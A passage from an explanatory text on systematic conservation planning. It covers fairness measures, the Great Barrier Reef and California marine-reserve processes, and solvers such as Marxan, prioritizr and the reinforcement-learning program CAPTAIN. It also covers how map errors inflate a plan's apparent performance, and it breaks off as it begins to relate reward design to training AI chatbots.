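In this formula, fⱼ is a plan's score on objective j, aⱼ is the level the decision-makers asked for, and λⱼ puts the objectives on a common scale. (The full version adds a small term to break ties.) If the decision-makers ask for 50 on both objectives, the compromise plan falls short by 5 on each, while each extreme plan falls short by 40 on one, so the computer returns the compromise. The decision-makers can then review it, change what they ask for and try again, so they stay involved after the formula is written.

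The groups affected by a plan still need to agree on what to ask for. A fishing association that expects to bargain may ask for nearly twice what it would accept, and the plan will shift in its favour.

### Measuring fairness

Planners can also make fairness an objective. In a 2013 paper, Benjamin Halpern and colleagues studied the trade-offs between conservation, cost and equity in California, the Raja Ampat islands in Indonesia, and the wider Coral Triangle region of Southeast Asia. They measured equity using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the invented bay, the Gini coefficient of the losses is 0 for the scattered closures and 0.70 for the single closure.

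Halpern and colleagues found that planners could often make a plan considerably fairer with little loss to conservation, but beyond a certain point, further gains in equity required larger losses. In other cases, depending on the place and the definition of equity, the trade-off was steady or there was none.

The definition matters because equal losses can be unfair. If village A earned only 12 a year, the scattered closures would take three-quarters of its income, but the Gini coefficient of the losses would still be 0. It would also be 0 if every village lost everything. Planners therefore need to measure how much people lose, preferably relative to what they have, as well as how equally the losses are shared.

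Halpern and colleagues also noted that researchers knew little about how fairness affects a plan's chance of success. If fairer plans are more likely to succeed, the apparent trade-off between fairness and conservation could reverse. Suppose an unfair plan would be worth 100 to wildlife if everyone obeyed it but has a 50% chance of lasting, while a fairer plan would be worth 90 and has an 80% chance. The expected values are 50 and 72, so the fairer plan is better for wildlife. These numbers are invented, and the case for fairness as a means to better conservation depends on the real ones, though fairness could still matter in itself whatever they are.

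A stricter rule is to choose the plan that is best for whichever group does worst. Silvestro and colleagues favour this rule because an average can hide a minority's losses, and because averaging opposed preferences can produce a compromise that suits nobody. If half a village wants to close the northern reef and half wants to close the southern one, closing half of each may please no one. But under this rule, benefits to anyone outside the worst-off group don't count. A plan that leaves all five villages with 41 would rank above one that leaves village A with 40 and the others with 50. The result also depends on which groups the planners list. If they list only villages, they may overlook women who collect shellfish on one closed beach.

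### Rezoning the Great Barrier Reef

The rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, which took effect in 2004, is the best-known example of planning by negotiation with help from software. *Establishing representative no-take areas in the Great Barrier Reef* (Fernandes, Day and colleagues, 2005) describes the park as nearly as large as Japan. Before the rezoning, less than 5% of the park was in no-take areas, where nobody may fish or collect. Most of these areas were on coral reefs or in the remote far north, and many of the park's 70 bioregions had almost none.

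The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA) began by having two independent committees write the rules. Scientists on one committee drew up 11 principles, which GBRMPA's *Biophysical Operational Principles* set out in 2002. No-take areas should be at least 20 km across, except along the coast, and should include whole reefs rather than parts of reefs. Most bioregions should have three or four no-take areas, so that a single disaster could not damage them all. Besides the 20% minimum for each bioregion, which had a few exceptions, particular habitats had their own minimums, such as 10% of known deepwater seagrass and about half of the most important habitat for dugongs, large marine mammals that eat seagrass.

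The committee expected these rules to put 25% to 30% of the park in no-take areas. It stressed that the percentages were minimums and that full protection would probably require more.

The other committee included people from the fishing industry, tourism research, an Aboriginal council and the conservation charity WWF. Its four principles were to fit no-take areas around the ways people used the park, to recognize social costs and benefits, to fit in with existing management and ownership, and to make the zones easy to understand and enforce. Planners could check a map against the 20% rule in seconds, but these principles had no percentages, so planners had to use judgement to decide whether a map was fair to a particular town.

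GBRMPA's staff then used Marxan to combine data on bioregions, fishing, special sites and the minimum levels of protection. *The Representative Areas Programme* (2006), a chapter of an Australian government review of the park's law, describes how Marxan produced "optimal" networks, which a planning team changed using local knowledge, public comments and the social principles. PANORAMA's *Development of GIS-based electronic information points*, a web page of advice from several parks, includes lessons from the rezoning that describe a smaller role for the software. Marxan could not handle the park's eight types of zone, and planners could not directly enter even a simple rule about minimum size. The software helped most by scoring each option against the objectives, so that planners could quickly see the effect of a proposed change.

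### What the public changed

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority asked for comments before it drew a map, and received 10,190 submissions in 2002. It published a draft in June 2003 and received another 21,500. Staff scanned each submission and coded its contents in a database, where they could sort comments by place or type of user. They then had three months to revise the plan, and made 94 changes, 66 for fishing interests and 28 for tourism and conservation.

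The 2006 review describes the process in the Capricorn Bunker region, a group of islands and reefs with six bioregions, three of them found nowhere else in the park. More than 1,150 submissions discussed the region or the waters around it. In response, the planners moved one no-take area south to avoid spanner crab and trawling grounds. They left Mast Head Island out of another to protect line fishing, recreational fishing and the collection of aquarium fish, and they greatly reduced the no-take area around One Tree Island. They kept a no-take area around Wilson Island, which suited tourism and protected a bioregion, but turned down requests to extend it.

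Most of these changes were concessions to people who fished. The written minimums limited them, because planners could move a boundary but still had to protect at least 20% of the bioregion. The final plan put about a third of the park in no-take areas, more than the scientists had expected. PANORAMA's lessons suggest this was partly because planners could protect well over 20% of a bioregion where there was less conflict. Some of the extra area was therefore probably where protection affected people least, which would be consistent with the plan closing little trawled seabed.

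Many participants in tourism, shipping, research and conservation praised the consultation, but many fishers thought it was biased against them. Some believed that GBRMPA had used what they told it to close their favourite places. The review found that GBRMPA had made this suspicion worse, though it did not endorse the accusation. A report explaining the zones came out with the draft plan, but the equivalent report on the final plan did not appear until November 2005, 16 months after the new zones became law. The suspicion also matters for later plans, because fishers who think that naming a good spot will get it closed have a reason to keep quiet or mislead the planners.

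The fishers' complaint about money resembles the example of village A. Across the park as a whole, the most valuable fishing grounds stayed largely open, and the government's economic analysis used totals of this kind. The review found that the effects "appeared to be locally very intense in some areas", and some owners said the plan had made their businesses unprofitable. The zones were probably not the only cause, since Queensland introduced several other controls on fishing around the same time.

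By May 2006 the government had allocated about $87 million in compensation and approved grants to more than 600 fishers and related businesses, according to a minister's statement reposted by Pick-upau (2006), a Brazilian environmental group. *Marine Reserves Reality Check* (2012), from the Australian think tank CPD, says the package eventually "blew out to $250 million" and calls it a poor model for later reserves. The fishing industry disagreed. When the government announced new marine reserves in 2012, the industry asked for hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because of this precedent, the news site Crikey reported.

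The size of the payments depended partly on who was eligible and how hard they lobbied, so it does not measure the harm the zones did. But compensation can make a plan fairer without changing the map, by moving losses from a few towns to taxpayers. Planners who expect to pay compensation should include it in their estimates from the start, since a plan with a low total cost may still need large payments to the people who bear most of that cost.

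### California's three attempts

In Australia, officials drew the boundaries and the public commented. California reversed these roles after two failures. The state's 1999 Marine Life Protection Act required officials to redesign a scattered collection of protected areas as a network. A team of scientists drew the first maps with little help from people who used the coast. When the state presented the maps at public meetings in 2001, fishers and others were furious, and officials abandoned them early in 2002.

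The first attempt had technical expertise but little local support. The second involved the public much more. Officials set up working groups of local people along the coast, but the state was in a budget crisis and could not provide the staff and money they needed. It suspended the work in early 2004.

Later in 2004, the state and a group of charitable foundations agreed to share the cost of a third attempt. They divided the coast into regions and dealt with them mostly one at a time. In each region, fishers, divers, conservationists and other local people formed a stakeholder group, which drew proposed networks on maps. A separate team of scientists scored the proposals, and the stakeholders revised them over several rounds. A task force with public policy experience oversaw the work and sent its recommendation to the state's Fish and Game Commission, which made the decision.

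The scientists' guidelines included numbers that anyone with a map could check. Each protected area should extend at least 5 to 10 km along the coast, and preferably 10 to 20 km, so that adult fish of many species would spend most of their lives inside it. Gaps between areas should be no more than 50 to 100 km, so that larvae could drift from one to the next. Each important habitat should appear in several areas. The scientists could tell a group that its proposal left too large a gap without telling it where to put another reserve. Economists estimated what each proposal would cost different fisheries, which made it harder to hide one port's losses in a regional total.

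The guidelines did not bind the task force or the commission. A stakeholder group often produced several rival proposals. On the south coast, the task force combined parts of these proposals into a new plan, while the groups on the north coast agreed on a single proposal. By the end of 2012, the state had a network of 124 protected areas covering about 16% of its waters, including about 9% where all fishing was banned. The planning took seven years and cost roughly $38 million, about half of it from the foundations.

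Tribes on the north coast objected to being treated as one interest among many in a stakeholder group, because they regarded gathering seaweed and shellfish as a right they had never given up. The final rules for that region allowed recognized tribes to keep gathering in many of the protected areas where other people could not.

Open Education Alberta's *The Social Dimension of Reserve Design* says that technical and decision-making teams are often separate in this way, because people who can run planning software seldom have the authority to decide how land is used. It adds that many negotiations turn into power struggles that push the technical work aside. California reduced that risk by scoring every proposal against the same published guidelines, though a group with enough political support could still get a low-scoring proposal adopted.

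### Plans that nobody carries out

The Australian and Californian plans became law, which is unusual. Andrew Knight and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published conservation plans in scientific journals, and reported in 2008 that two-thirds of the plans had led to no conservation action, mainly because most of the researchers had never planned for anyone to carry them out.

The survey shows that, for most of the published plans, the set of sites the solver reported as optimal had no effect on what happened to the land. It does not show that governments ignore two-thirds of the plans they commission, because many journal articles are written to demonstrate a method, and agencies' own plans may never appear in a journal. The figure also relies on the authors' own reports, and they may not know everything that followed or may overstate their influence. Even when a plan led to action,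 that does not show that it helped wildlife.

Araújo (2025), in *Conflicting rationalities limit the uptake of spatial conservation prioritizations*, argues that planners have judged their work by the wrong kinds of reason. A technical reason for a plan is that it meets its targets, and an economic one is that it does so cheaply. Communities also want to know whether the plan is fair and meets their needs, and politicians want to know whether enough powerful people will support it. A plan can be excellent by technical and economic standards and still not be adopted because it fails the social or political ones. Araújo cites a review of 2,456 planning studies in which only 6% considered social dimensions.

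Araújo wants planners to treat their plans as support for decisions rather than as answers. Local people and officials would help set the goals and collect the data, and planners would offer several scenarios with different trade-offs. Government leaders would act as "deal brokers" between the groups. Araújo accepts that this takes more time and money at the start, but expects it to save the cost of failed plans. California's first attempt makes this plausible, although Araújo does not measure the saving. Araújo also expects planning to be harder in crowded places such as Europe than at sea, where the public owns the water and fewer people have competing claims.

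If planners take this advice too far and offer only what powerful groups will accept, they return to protecting land nobody wants. Even if nobody expects to carry out an unconstrained plan, it is a useful reference point for measuring how much wildlife would be lost under each compromise.

### The dispute over global maps

The gap between planners and local people is widest when the plan covers the whole world. Since the 2000s, researchers have published many global maps of the best places to protect or restore. In 2021, Carina Wyborn and Megan Evans argued that conservation "needs to break free from global priority mapping". They thought the maps had once been valuable but were now of doubtful use, and that making more could crowd out other research. They also wrote, as quoted by Silvestro and colleagues, that the maps "embody a technocratic view of environmental decision-making" and erase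 "local context and difference".

A global map might, for example, show a forest as a high priority because it has many rare species and cheap land. It would not show that the land is cheap because the government has never recognized its inhabitants' ownership, or that their customs already protect half of the forest. The founders of early reserves often removed such people by force. A donor who sees only the priority score may pay for a park that requires evicting the forest's inhabitants.

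Rebecca Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues replied in 2022 that conservation needs both global and local knowledge. Some questions are global, such as how to divide international funding or which imported crops cause the most damage, and planners can't answer them with a local study. Local priorities can also leave gaps that planners can see only at a larger scale.

The two sides disagree more about how people use global maps than about what the maps show. A global map can help a fund decide which countries to approach first, but it is a poor basis for drawing a park boundary. Wyborn and Evans's point that global mapping crowds out work with communities still holds, because researchers can make a global map at a desk with public data, while working with a community takes years and may produce fewer publications.

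Silvestro and colleagues propose a way to join the two. Their program, CAPTAIN, uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn the most reward. At present the reward comes from biodiversity and cost data. They would add a second part:

total reward = reward from biodiversity and costs + α × reward from local people's feedback

The number α sets how much local preferences count. People could choose between pairs of maps, mark places such as sacred sites and hunting grounds, or describe their concerns in words, which the software would turn into numbers. Planners would show them the revised plan and repeat the process until the plan was acceptable. AI developers use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models.

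The proposal has not been tried with a real community. Silvestro and colleagues suggest first testing the software by having language models play the parts of local people, but insist that this must never replace consultation. They recognize that the most vocal or best-connected people may dominate the feedback, which is one reason they want the plan to serve the worst-off group. Their method could handle more comments than a team of planners can, but people may trust it less. According to PANORAMA's lessons from the Great Barrier Reef, some stakeholders are wary of models they do not understand. A farmer will also find it harder to question a learned reward than a line on a map.

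### Who may set the weights

Every method in this section requires someone to choose a number, whether a weight, a limit, a target or α. If analysts choose it, they decide how much one group must give up for another. Araújo notes that people can see this as "power appropriation", with scientists taking over decisions that belong to politicians.

Scientists can set the conservation minimums and leave the rest to politics, as happened on the Great Barrier Reef, but the 20% rule they set there was partly a judgement about values. They acknowledged that they knew too little about individual species to calculate exact amounts, and they also considered the need for caution and what other countries expected of Australia. Another committee with the same evidence and less concern about risk could have chosen 10%. The scientists' judgement gained authority because GBRMPA published it for comment, a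 minister accepted the resulting plan, and either house of parliament could have rejected that plan.

Local people have a strong claim to decide, since they bear most of the burden and often know the place best. Other people also have a stake. Someone in a distant city may care whether a turtle survives, and people not yet born cannot comment on the plan. Elected governments can represent some of these wider interests, but the majority that elects them can always outvote a small village.

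Some claims should not be given a weight. If a community owns a forest, a solver that puts a high weight on the community's preferences can still take the forest when the gain elsewhere is large enough. Recognizing the community's ownership requires planners to get its consent before including the forest in the plan. Lassen and Swiderska (2026), in *Achieving 30x30*, call on governments to recognize Indigenous and traditional territories and make the management of conserved areas fairer as part of meeting the 30x30 target.

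Once planners have respected such rights, the remaining weights are a political choice, which an accountable body should make in public. Planners can help by running the analysis once with each group's preferred weights and comparing the maps. If 80 of the 100 planning units in each plan are the same, the groups can protect those 80 without agreeing on the weights and discuss only the other 20.

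## Solving the problem and checking the answer

Once planners have settled the targets, costs and weights, they need a solver to search for the best plan, because there are too many plans to check them all. Even a region with 100 planning units has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible plans (Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues, *Marxan User Manual*, 2020). Solvers differ in how close they get to the best plan and in whether they can prove how close they are. Planners then have to find out whether the plan that is best according to their data would also be good for the land.

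### Greedy rules and simulated annealing

A greedy rule adds the site that looks best at each step and never removes one. It is fast and easy to explain, but an early choice can turn out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example, starting with the richest site led to a plan with three sites instead of two.

Simulated annealing, the method most Marxan users choose, can undo its choices. It repeatedly makes a small random change to the plan, such as adding or dropping a planning unit, and calculates the new score, where lower is better. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse. In the standard version, the chance of accepting a worse plan is e^(−d/t), where d is the increase in the score and t is a number called the temperature. A change that adds 2 to the score has an 82% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 10, and a 14% chance at a temperature of 1. The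 program lowers the temperature gradually, so it accepts bad changes more readily at first than it does later. *Marxan Good Practices Handbook* (Ardron, Possingham and Klein, 2010) explains that accepting some bad changes keeps the search from getting stuck at a plan that no small change can improve, the usual problem with greedy methods.

Marxan needs one score that can compare plans that meet every target with plans that don't:

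score = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + b × L + Σⱼ FⱼRⱼ(sⱼ / Tⱼ)

The first term is the cost of the selected planning units. L is the total length of the reserves' boundaries, and b is the weight planners give to keeping them short, which favours compact reserves. In the last term, sⱼ is how far the plan falls short of the target Tⱼ for feature j, and is zero once the plan meets the target. Rⱼ is an estimate of the cost of meeting that target, and Fⱼ is the penalty factor, which planners choose.

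Serra-Sogas and colleagues illustrate the score with three species and square planning units that each cost 1 and have sides of length 1. The boundary weight is 1, and each missing species adds a penalty of 10. The first three plans below are theirs, but the last plan and the penalty of 2 are invented.

| Plan | Cost | Boundary | Species missed | Score with penalty of 10 | Score with penalty of 2 |
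|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Two units, one species missing | 2 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 10 |
| Two units, all species included | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| No units | 0 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 6 |

With a penalty of 10, the best plan protects all three species in two units. With a penalty of 2, the solver correctly finds that the best plan protects nothing, because the penalties for missing all three targets add up to less than the price of the land. In a real region, a low penalty would more often cause Marxan to miss the targets for a few features that are expensive to protect, which may be the ones that farmers or builders threaten most.

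Planners therefore calibrate Marxan by trying several penalty factors and checking which targets each plan misses. If the factor is too large, the search can reject almost any change that temporarily breaks a target, even if a cheaper plan is only a few steps further on. They also need to test the boundary weight, because it has to put metres and dollars on a comparable scale.

### Exact solvers

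Integer programming can prove that a plan is optimal. The solver first allows plans to include fractions of a planning unit, which makes the problem much easier. The cheapest fractional plan never costs more than the cheapest real plan, so its cost is a lower limit. The solver then picks a unit that this plan includes only in part and splits the problem into two branches, one that includes the whole unit and one that leaves it out. It keeps splitting, and drops any branch whose lower limit is above the cost of a complete plan it has already found. When no remaining branch could contain a cheaper plan, the cheapest plan found is optimal.

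Users of an exact solver can also stop it early and know how much cheaper the best plan could be. In *Multi-Objective Spatial Prioritisation for Protected-Area Network Expansion in Xinjiang, China*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prioritizr with an exact solver and accepted an optimality gap of at most 0.6%. If a plan with that gap costs 1,000, no plan that meets the same targets can cost less than about 994. Simulated annealing gives no such limit, so a Marxan user can't tell from the result whether a much cheaper plan exists.

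*Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing* (Schuster, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) compared exact solvers with Marxan on 135 reserve-planning problems. The problems covered up to 72 bird species in the Pacific Northwest, used assessed land values as costs, and varied in their targets, number of species and number of planning units. The exact plans were between 0.8% and 52.5% cheaper than the best of ten runs of a calibrated Marxan, with a median saving of 12.6%. In one comparison at a 30% target, the exact plan saved $55 million, enough to protect another 961 hectares.

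Exact solvers were also faster. For the hardest problem, trying every combination of Marxan settings took more than five days. Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the optimum in 30 seconds, and SYMPHONY, a free one, took 28 minutes. Marxan did reasonably well on small problems with low targets. The researchers helped develop prioritizr, so they had an interest in the result, but cost is an objective measure when both programs must meet the same targets.

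An exact solver treats targets as conditions that every plan must satisfy, whereas Marxan can miss them if the penalty is low. If no plan meets all the targets, the exact solver reports that. Users who want compact reserves still have to choose a boundary weight. prioritizr's *Calibrating trade-offs tutorial* explains that the best balance depends on factors such as the budget, how connected the species' habitat needs to be, and what managers can handle.

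### Learning a sequence of decisions

Marxan and prioritizr normally produce a complete plan that assumes conditions won't change, but governments add reserves over many years while farms spread and species move. Reinforcement learning can train a program to make these decisions one after another. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN, the program that researchers later proposed training on local people's feedback.

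CAPTAIN learns in a simulated region where species reproduce, spread and die as the climate and human disturbance change. At each step, a neural network receives facts about every possible reserve, such as its cost and how many unprotected species it has, and calculates the probability of choosing each one. Training makes many copies of the network with small random changes, runs each copy through a whole simulation, and shifts the network towards the changes that earned the most reward. The reward might be the number of surviving species. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* extends the approach to choosing where to restore damaged habitat.

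When both programs had to spend their whole budget at once, CAPTAIN lost fewer species than Marxan in 64% of 250 simulations, and reduced species loss by 9.2% on average. When they added one reserve at a time and CAPTAIN received a new survey at each step, it did better in 77.2% of simulations, with an average reduction of 18.5%. But CAPTAIN was trained in the same kind of simulated world and rewarded for preventing extinctions, while Marxan is designed to meet targets at low cost.

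Silvestro and colleagues also tried both programs on real maps of 1,517 tree species in Madagascar. The budget could cover at most 10% of the planning units, and the target was 10% of every species' range. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of its runs, compared with at most 2% for Marxan. Plans that met every target therefore existed in most cases, and an exact solver would also have found them given enough time. The comparison shows a weakness of Marxan, or of its settings, more than a need for reinforcement learning in a static problem.

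In the same simulations, the researchers tested the effect of the objective by rewarding CAPTAIN for protected area instead of surviving species. It chose the cheapest cells and protected 27.6% more of them than a random policy did, but it also lost 13.6% more species. The program was good at maximizing both rewards, and its skill at maximizing protected area caused the additional species loss.

In *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) gave CAPTAIN a more advanced training method that can identify which individual decisions improved the result. They tested it on 583 marine species around New Zealand, with a budget of 17,000 cells. The table shows how many species the model projected to be in each extinction-risk category.

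| Training method | Cells chosen per step | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 30 | 12 | 60 | – |
| Original method | 1,000 | 18 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Original method | 50 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 58 hours |
| New method | 50 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 19 hours |

The new method left no species in the endangered category, but most of this improvement came from choosing 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000. When Quintero Ossa and colleagues retrained the original method to choose 50 at a time, it did just as well. The new method's main advantage was that it trained about three times faster. They trained each version only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

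### Why the best-looking site disappoints

All these solvers treat the map as correct. Random errors in the map create a bias even if the surveyors are as likely to underestimate a site as to overestimate it.

Suppose every site in a region is truly worth 10, and the estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of them fall between 8 and 12. A planner who picks the site with the highest estimate will on average expect it to be worth about 13.1 if there are 10 sites and about 15.0 if there are 100, although it is worth only 10 in both cases.

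The highest estimate usually belongs to a site whose value the surveyors overestimated, an effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. The effect grows stronger as more sites are searched. In this example, all the sites are equal, so the planner loses nothing by picking one over another. The harm comes from acting on the inflated estimate, for instance by paying 14 for the site or deciding that a target has been met and no more land is needed.

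If planners know roughly how much sites really differ, they can move each estimate towards the average:

expected value = average + (estimate − average) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the survey errors. Suppose true values vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so V is 4. Site P scores 15 in a brief survey whose errors have a standard deviation of 4, so E is 16. Site Q scores 13 in a thorough survey whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, so E is 1. The corrected values are 11 for P and 12.4 for Q, so Q is the better choice. This corrects for random errors, but not for a mistake that affects every site, such as a habitat model that always overestimates value.

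### Apparent and true performance

With real data, nobody knows the true map, so nobody can measure how far a plan's results fall short of what it predicted. Langford, Gordon and Bastin (2009), in *When do conservation planning methods deliver?*, therefore simulated the problem. To make the correct map, they spread 200 species over 1,600 patches of habitat, copying patterns of rarity and richness from plant surveys in the Australian state of Victoria, and gave each patch a random price. They then made an apparent map by adding false patches at random until each species seemed to have 30% more habitat than it did.

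The planning methods used only the apparent map, and each plan had to include every species at least once. "Simple richness" selected patches in order of their number of species, while "unprotected richness" counted only species the plan didn't yet include. The third method was Zonation, the ranking program described earlier. The table shows the budget each method needed as a share of the price of the whole landscape.

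| Method | Budget that appeared to be enough | Budget that was truly enough |
|---|---|---|
| Zonation | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Unprotected richness | 4.3% | 31.4% |
| Simple richness | 32.8% | 34.1% |
| Random choice, on average | about 67% | about 77% |

On the apparent map, simple richness seemed to cost almost eight times as much as unprotected richness, but on the correct map unprotected richness was only 8% cheaper. An efficient plan includes many species in only one patch, so a single false record can leave a species out. With 30% extra habitat on the map, about 23% of the records are false. If a plan relied on one randomly chosen record for each of the 200 species, it would miss about 46 of them. With two independent records for each species, it would miss about 11, so the duplicate records that simple richness wasted money on also protected it from errors.

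A better search method still helped, because Zonation produced the cheapest plan on both maps. That may be partly because its setting favoured keeping large shares of narrow-range species' habitat, which would also provide duplicates. But the plan's true cost was nearly three times its apparent cost. Schuster and colleagues found a saving of about 13%, though for a different region and problem, and an error in the map can matter much more than a saving of that size.

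The results also depended on how the species were distributed. When Langford and colleagues spread them evenly across the landscape instead of concentrating them in rich patches, the true cost of the unprotected richness method rose to 15 times its apparent cost, and the method did worse than choosing at random. A planner who tested the methods on only one landscape would not have seen this dependence.

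In another experiment, Marxan had to include the 50 rarest species using a small budget and maps that exaggerated habitat by 50%. It appeared to include them all but actually included only 56%. When the list also included the next 25 rarest species, Marxan actually included 66% of the original 50. The longer list may have accidentally given those species some protection against the map errors, though this was one simulated case.

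Langford and colleagues also simulated animal populations around Melbourne over 100 years to test survival as well as representation. Marxan met every habitat target it was given. The researchers then calculated how large the target would have to be to keep a species' expected minimum population above 20% of what it would be with no habitat loss, assuming all unprotected habitat disappeared.

| Error in the map | Target needed for striped legless lizard | Target needed for ringtail possum |
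|---|---|---|
| None | 300 hectares | 100 hectares |
| Habitat supports half as many animals as expected | 500 hectares | 300 hectares |
| Map exaggerates habitat by 50% | More than 600 hectares | 600 hectares |
| Both errors, with lower starting populations | More than 600 hectares | More than 600 hectares |

If a planner had set a target of 300 hectares for the lizard, the plan would have met that target under all four conditions, but the lizard would have stayed above the threshold only if the map was correct.

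### Testing on problems with known answers

*Raising the bar for systematic conservation planning* (Langford, Gordon and colleagues, 2011) argued that the whole field should test its methods this way. Most studies used one real region with unknown errors in its data, so they could show only how well a method appeared to work there. The paper recommended that researchers start with a map they define as true, add realistic errors to a copy, plan with both versions, and compare the results. It also recommended combining several kinds of error and repeating the test on landscapes with different patterns of species and costs.

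They had a harder criticism of sensitivity analysis, in which planners change the inputs slightly and see whether the plan changes. It can expose a fragile plan, but they identified three faults in relying on it:

1. A plan can be stable and still be wrong, because small changes don't reveal an error shared by every run.
2. Planners usually change one input at a time, although errors can interact.
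3. Planners often choose the size of the changes by opinion, without measuring how large the errors really are.

Simulated tests are also limited because they contain only the errors that researchers thought to include. Langford and colleagues accept that planners rarely know how errors in costs or species maps are distributed. In *Using machine learning to predict and reduce spatial error*, Langford (2011) proposed training software on simulated landscapes to predict where a real plan is likely to be wrong, but this still depends on the simulations resembling the real region. Still, a method that fails in a simple simulation is a poor choice for a more complicated real region.

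### Comparing several good plans

Because Marxan searches randomly, each run can produce a different plan, and many of these plans may be almost equally cheap. Exact solvers can also supply alternatives if users ask for several near-optimal plans. If costs are uncertain by 10%, a planner has little reason to insist on a plan that appears 1% cheaper than another. Ardron and colleagues recommend having many options because one may avoid a conflict with landowners or fit better with another goal.

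Planners often combine these plans into a map of selection frequency, the share of good plans that include each planning unit. Ardron and colleagues warn that this isn't the same as irreplaceability, which measures how far a plan depends on a unit to meet its targets. Suppose a rare orchid grows in only two sites, X and Y, which cost the same. If each of 100 plans includes only one of them, X and Y will each have a frequency of about 50%. An official who protects only units with a frequency above 80% will leave out both sites and lose the orchid. A site with ordinary species may appear in every plan because it is cheap.

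A high frequency also doesn't mean that the data are right. If the only record of a frog mistakenly places it in a car park, every plan that meets the frog's target will include the car park. Its frequency will be 100%, and more runs will not reveal the mistake.

Sensitivity runs change the problem itself. Han and colleagues tried six sets of changes to their plan for Xinjiang. They adjusted the targets for species, connected habitat, ecosystem services (such as water supply) and ecosystem types, doubled the weight of each part of the cost in turn, and varied the boundary penalty. They report that the extent of the priority areas hardly changed, but the plan also had a target of covering 30% of the region, which would keep the extent fairly steady whatever else they changed. A better test is whether the plan still selects the same places.

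The plan's cost measure was an index of human pressure, based on grazing, transport and mining. Changing the index's weights could show whether the plan depended on one of those pressures more than another, but not whether planners should avoid land under pressure at all. Avoiding that land is the choice most likely to produce residual reserves. A useful set of sensitivity runs would include at least one with a different kind of cost, such as the price of land, and one that credits avoided loss.

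### Planning for errors

Some methods include uncertainty in the objective. A simple version subtracts a margin for error from each estimate before the solver sees it:

cautious value = estimate − a × uncertainty

The number a sets how cautious the planner wants to be. Suppose one site has an estimated value of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.4, and another has 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1. If a is 0, the first site is better. If a is 1, the cautious values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the second is better.

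Atte Moilanen and colleagues developed a worst-case method of this kind for Zonation in 2006. If the planner can state the largest possible error in the habitat maps, the method guarantees a minimum level of representation for each species. In 2011, Langford and colleagues called it the best example, and perhaps the only one, of a rigorous limit on the harm that uncertainty can do to a plan. The guarantee fails if the errors are larger than the planner assumed. Planning for the worst case also favours well-surveyed places, so it can steer reserves towards roads and research stations and away from remote, unsurveyed forests.

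Quintero Ossa and colleagues tried a different form of caution, training CAPTAIN only on the worst quarter of simulated outcomes. This version left slightly fewer species in the milder risk categories than an otherwise similar version, but it left two species endangered, while the other left none. The researchers explain that the simulated disturbances were too mild to test the idea. Ten patterns of disturbance produced the same number of species in each risk category, so the worst outcomes were no worse than the average.

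### Expert review and new surveys

People who know a region can catch errors that no solver would detect, such as a selected wetland that has since been drained. *Development by Design in Colombia*, which used Marxan to choose potential conservation areas, says the program depends on experts to review and revise its results. Experts also overlook things, and may defend the places they have studied. Removing one site can also leave a species out of the plan, so planners should score the plan again after every change. If experts keep rejecting sites for the same reason, such as being too small, that reason probably belongs in the objective.

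The most direct check is to visit the selected sites before buying them. In the example where every site was worth 10, a second survey of the winner would give 10 on average, because the second survey's error didn't affect the planner's choice. The new survey works like the held-out tests of surrogates. Planners should also survey some sites that the plan left out, because the first survey may have underrated them.

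Surveys need repeating as conditions change. In Silvestro and colleagues' simulations, CAPTAIN saved 20% more species than a random policy when it had one perfect survey at the start. It saved 24.9% more than the random policy when it had repeated surveys with errors typical of volunteers' records, and 26% more when the repeated surveys had no errors. Up-to-date information therefore mattered more than perfect accuracy. But every survey strategy cost the same in the simulations, so the results do not show whether repeated surveys are worth their extra cost.

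### Whether systematic planning helps species

Even a plan that passes all these checks may not save more species than the government would have saved without it. The matching studies described earlier don't test this, because they measure the effect of protection rather than the effect of planning. Evaluators need to compare the reserves created through a systematic plan with those the government would otherwise have created.

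Emma McIntosh and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind. Their 2017 review described many possible benefits, including better knowledge, more trust between groups, closer cooperation and direct benefits to biodiversity, but found that few projects had been properly evaluated. Their 2018 worldwide survey of the evidence, "Absence of evidence for the conservation outcomes of systematic conservation planning", found that few studies reported what had happened after a plan, and most of those lacked a comparison that could separate the plan's effects from other changes.

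This doesn't show that systematic planning fails. Good comparisons are hard because plans take years to carry out and governments often change them meanwhile. The simulations give some reason to expect benefits, since Zonation needed only a tenth of the budget that random choice did, even with a bad map. But governments don't choose reserves at random, and a systematic plan that minimizes cost can produce residual reserves much like the ones governments would have chosen anyway.

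Planners could make later evaluations easier by asking officials, before the analysis begins, to record which places they would protect without it. Evaluators would then know what the alternative to the plan was, and could track both those places and the ones the plan selected. They would still have to estimate how each place would have fared under the other choice.

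## Applying these steps to the objective of an AI system

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, the method behind the reserve-planning program CAPTAIN. Training makes actions more likely if they earn a high score, called the reward. In a video game, a few lines of code can calculate the reward. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is, so chatbot developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For programming tasks, the reward usually depends on whether the code passes automatic tests.

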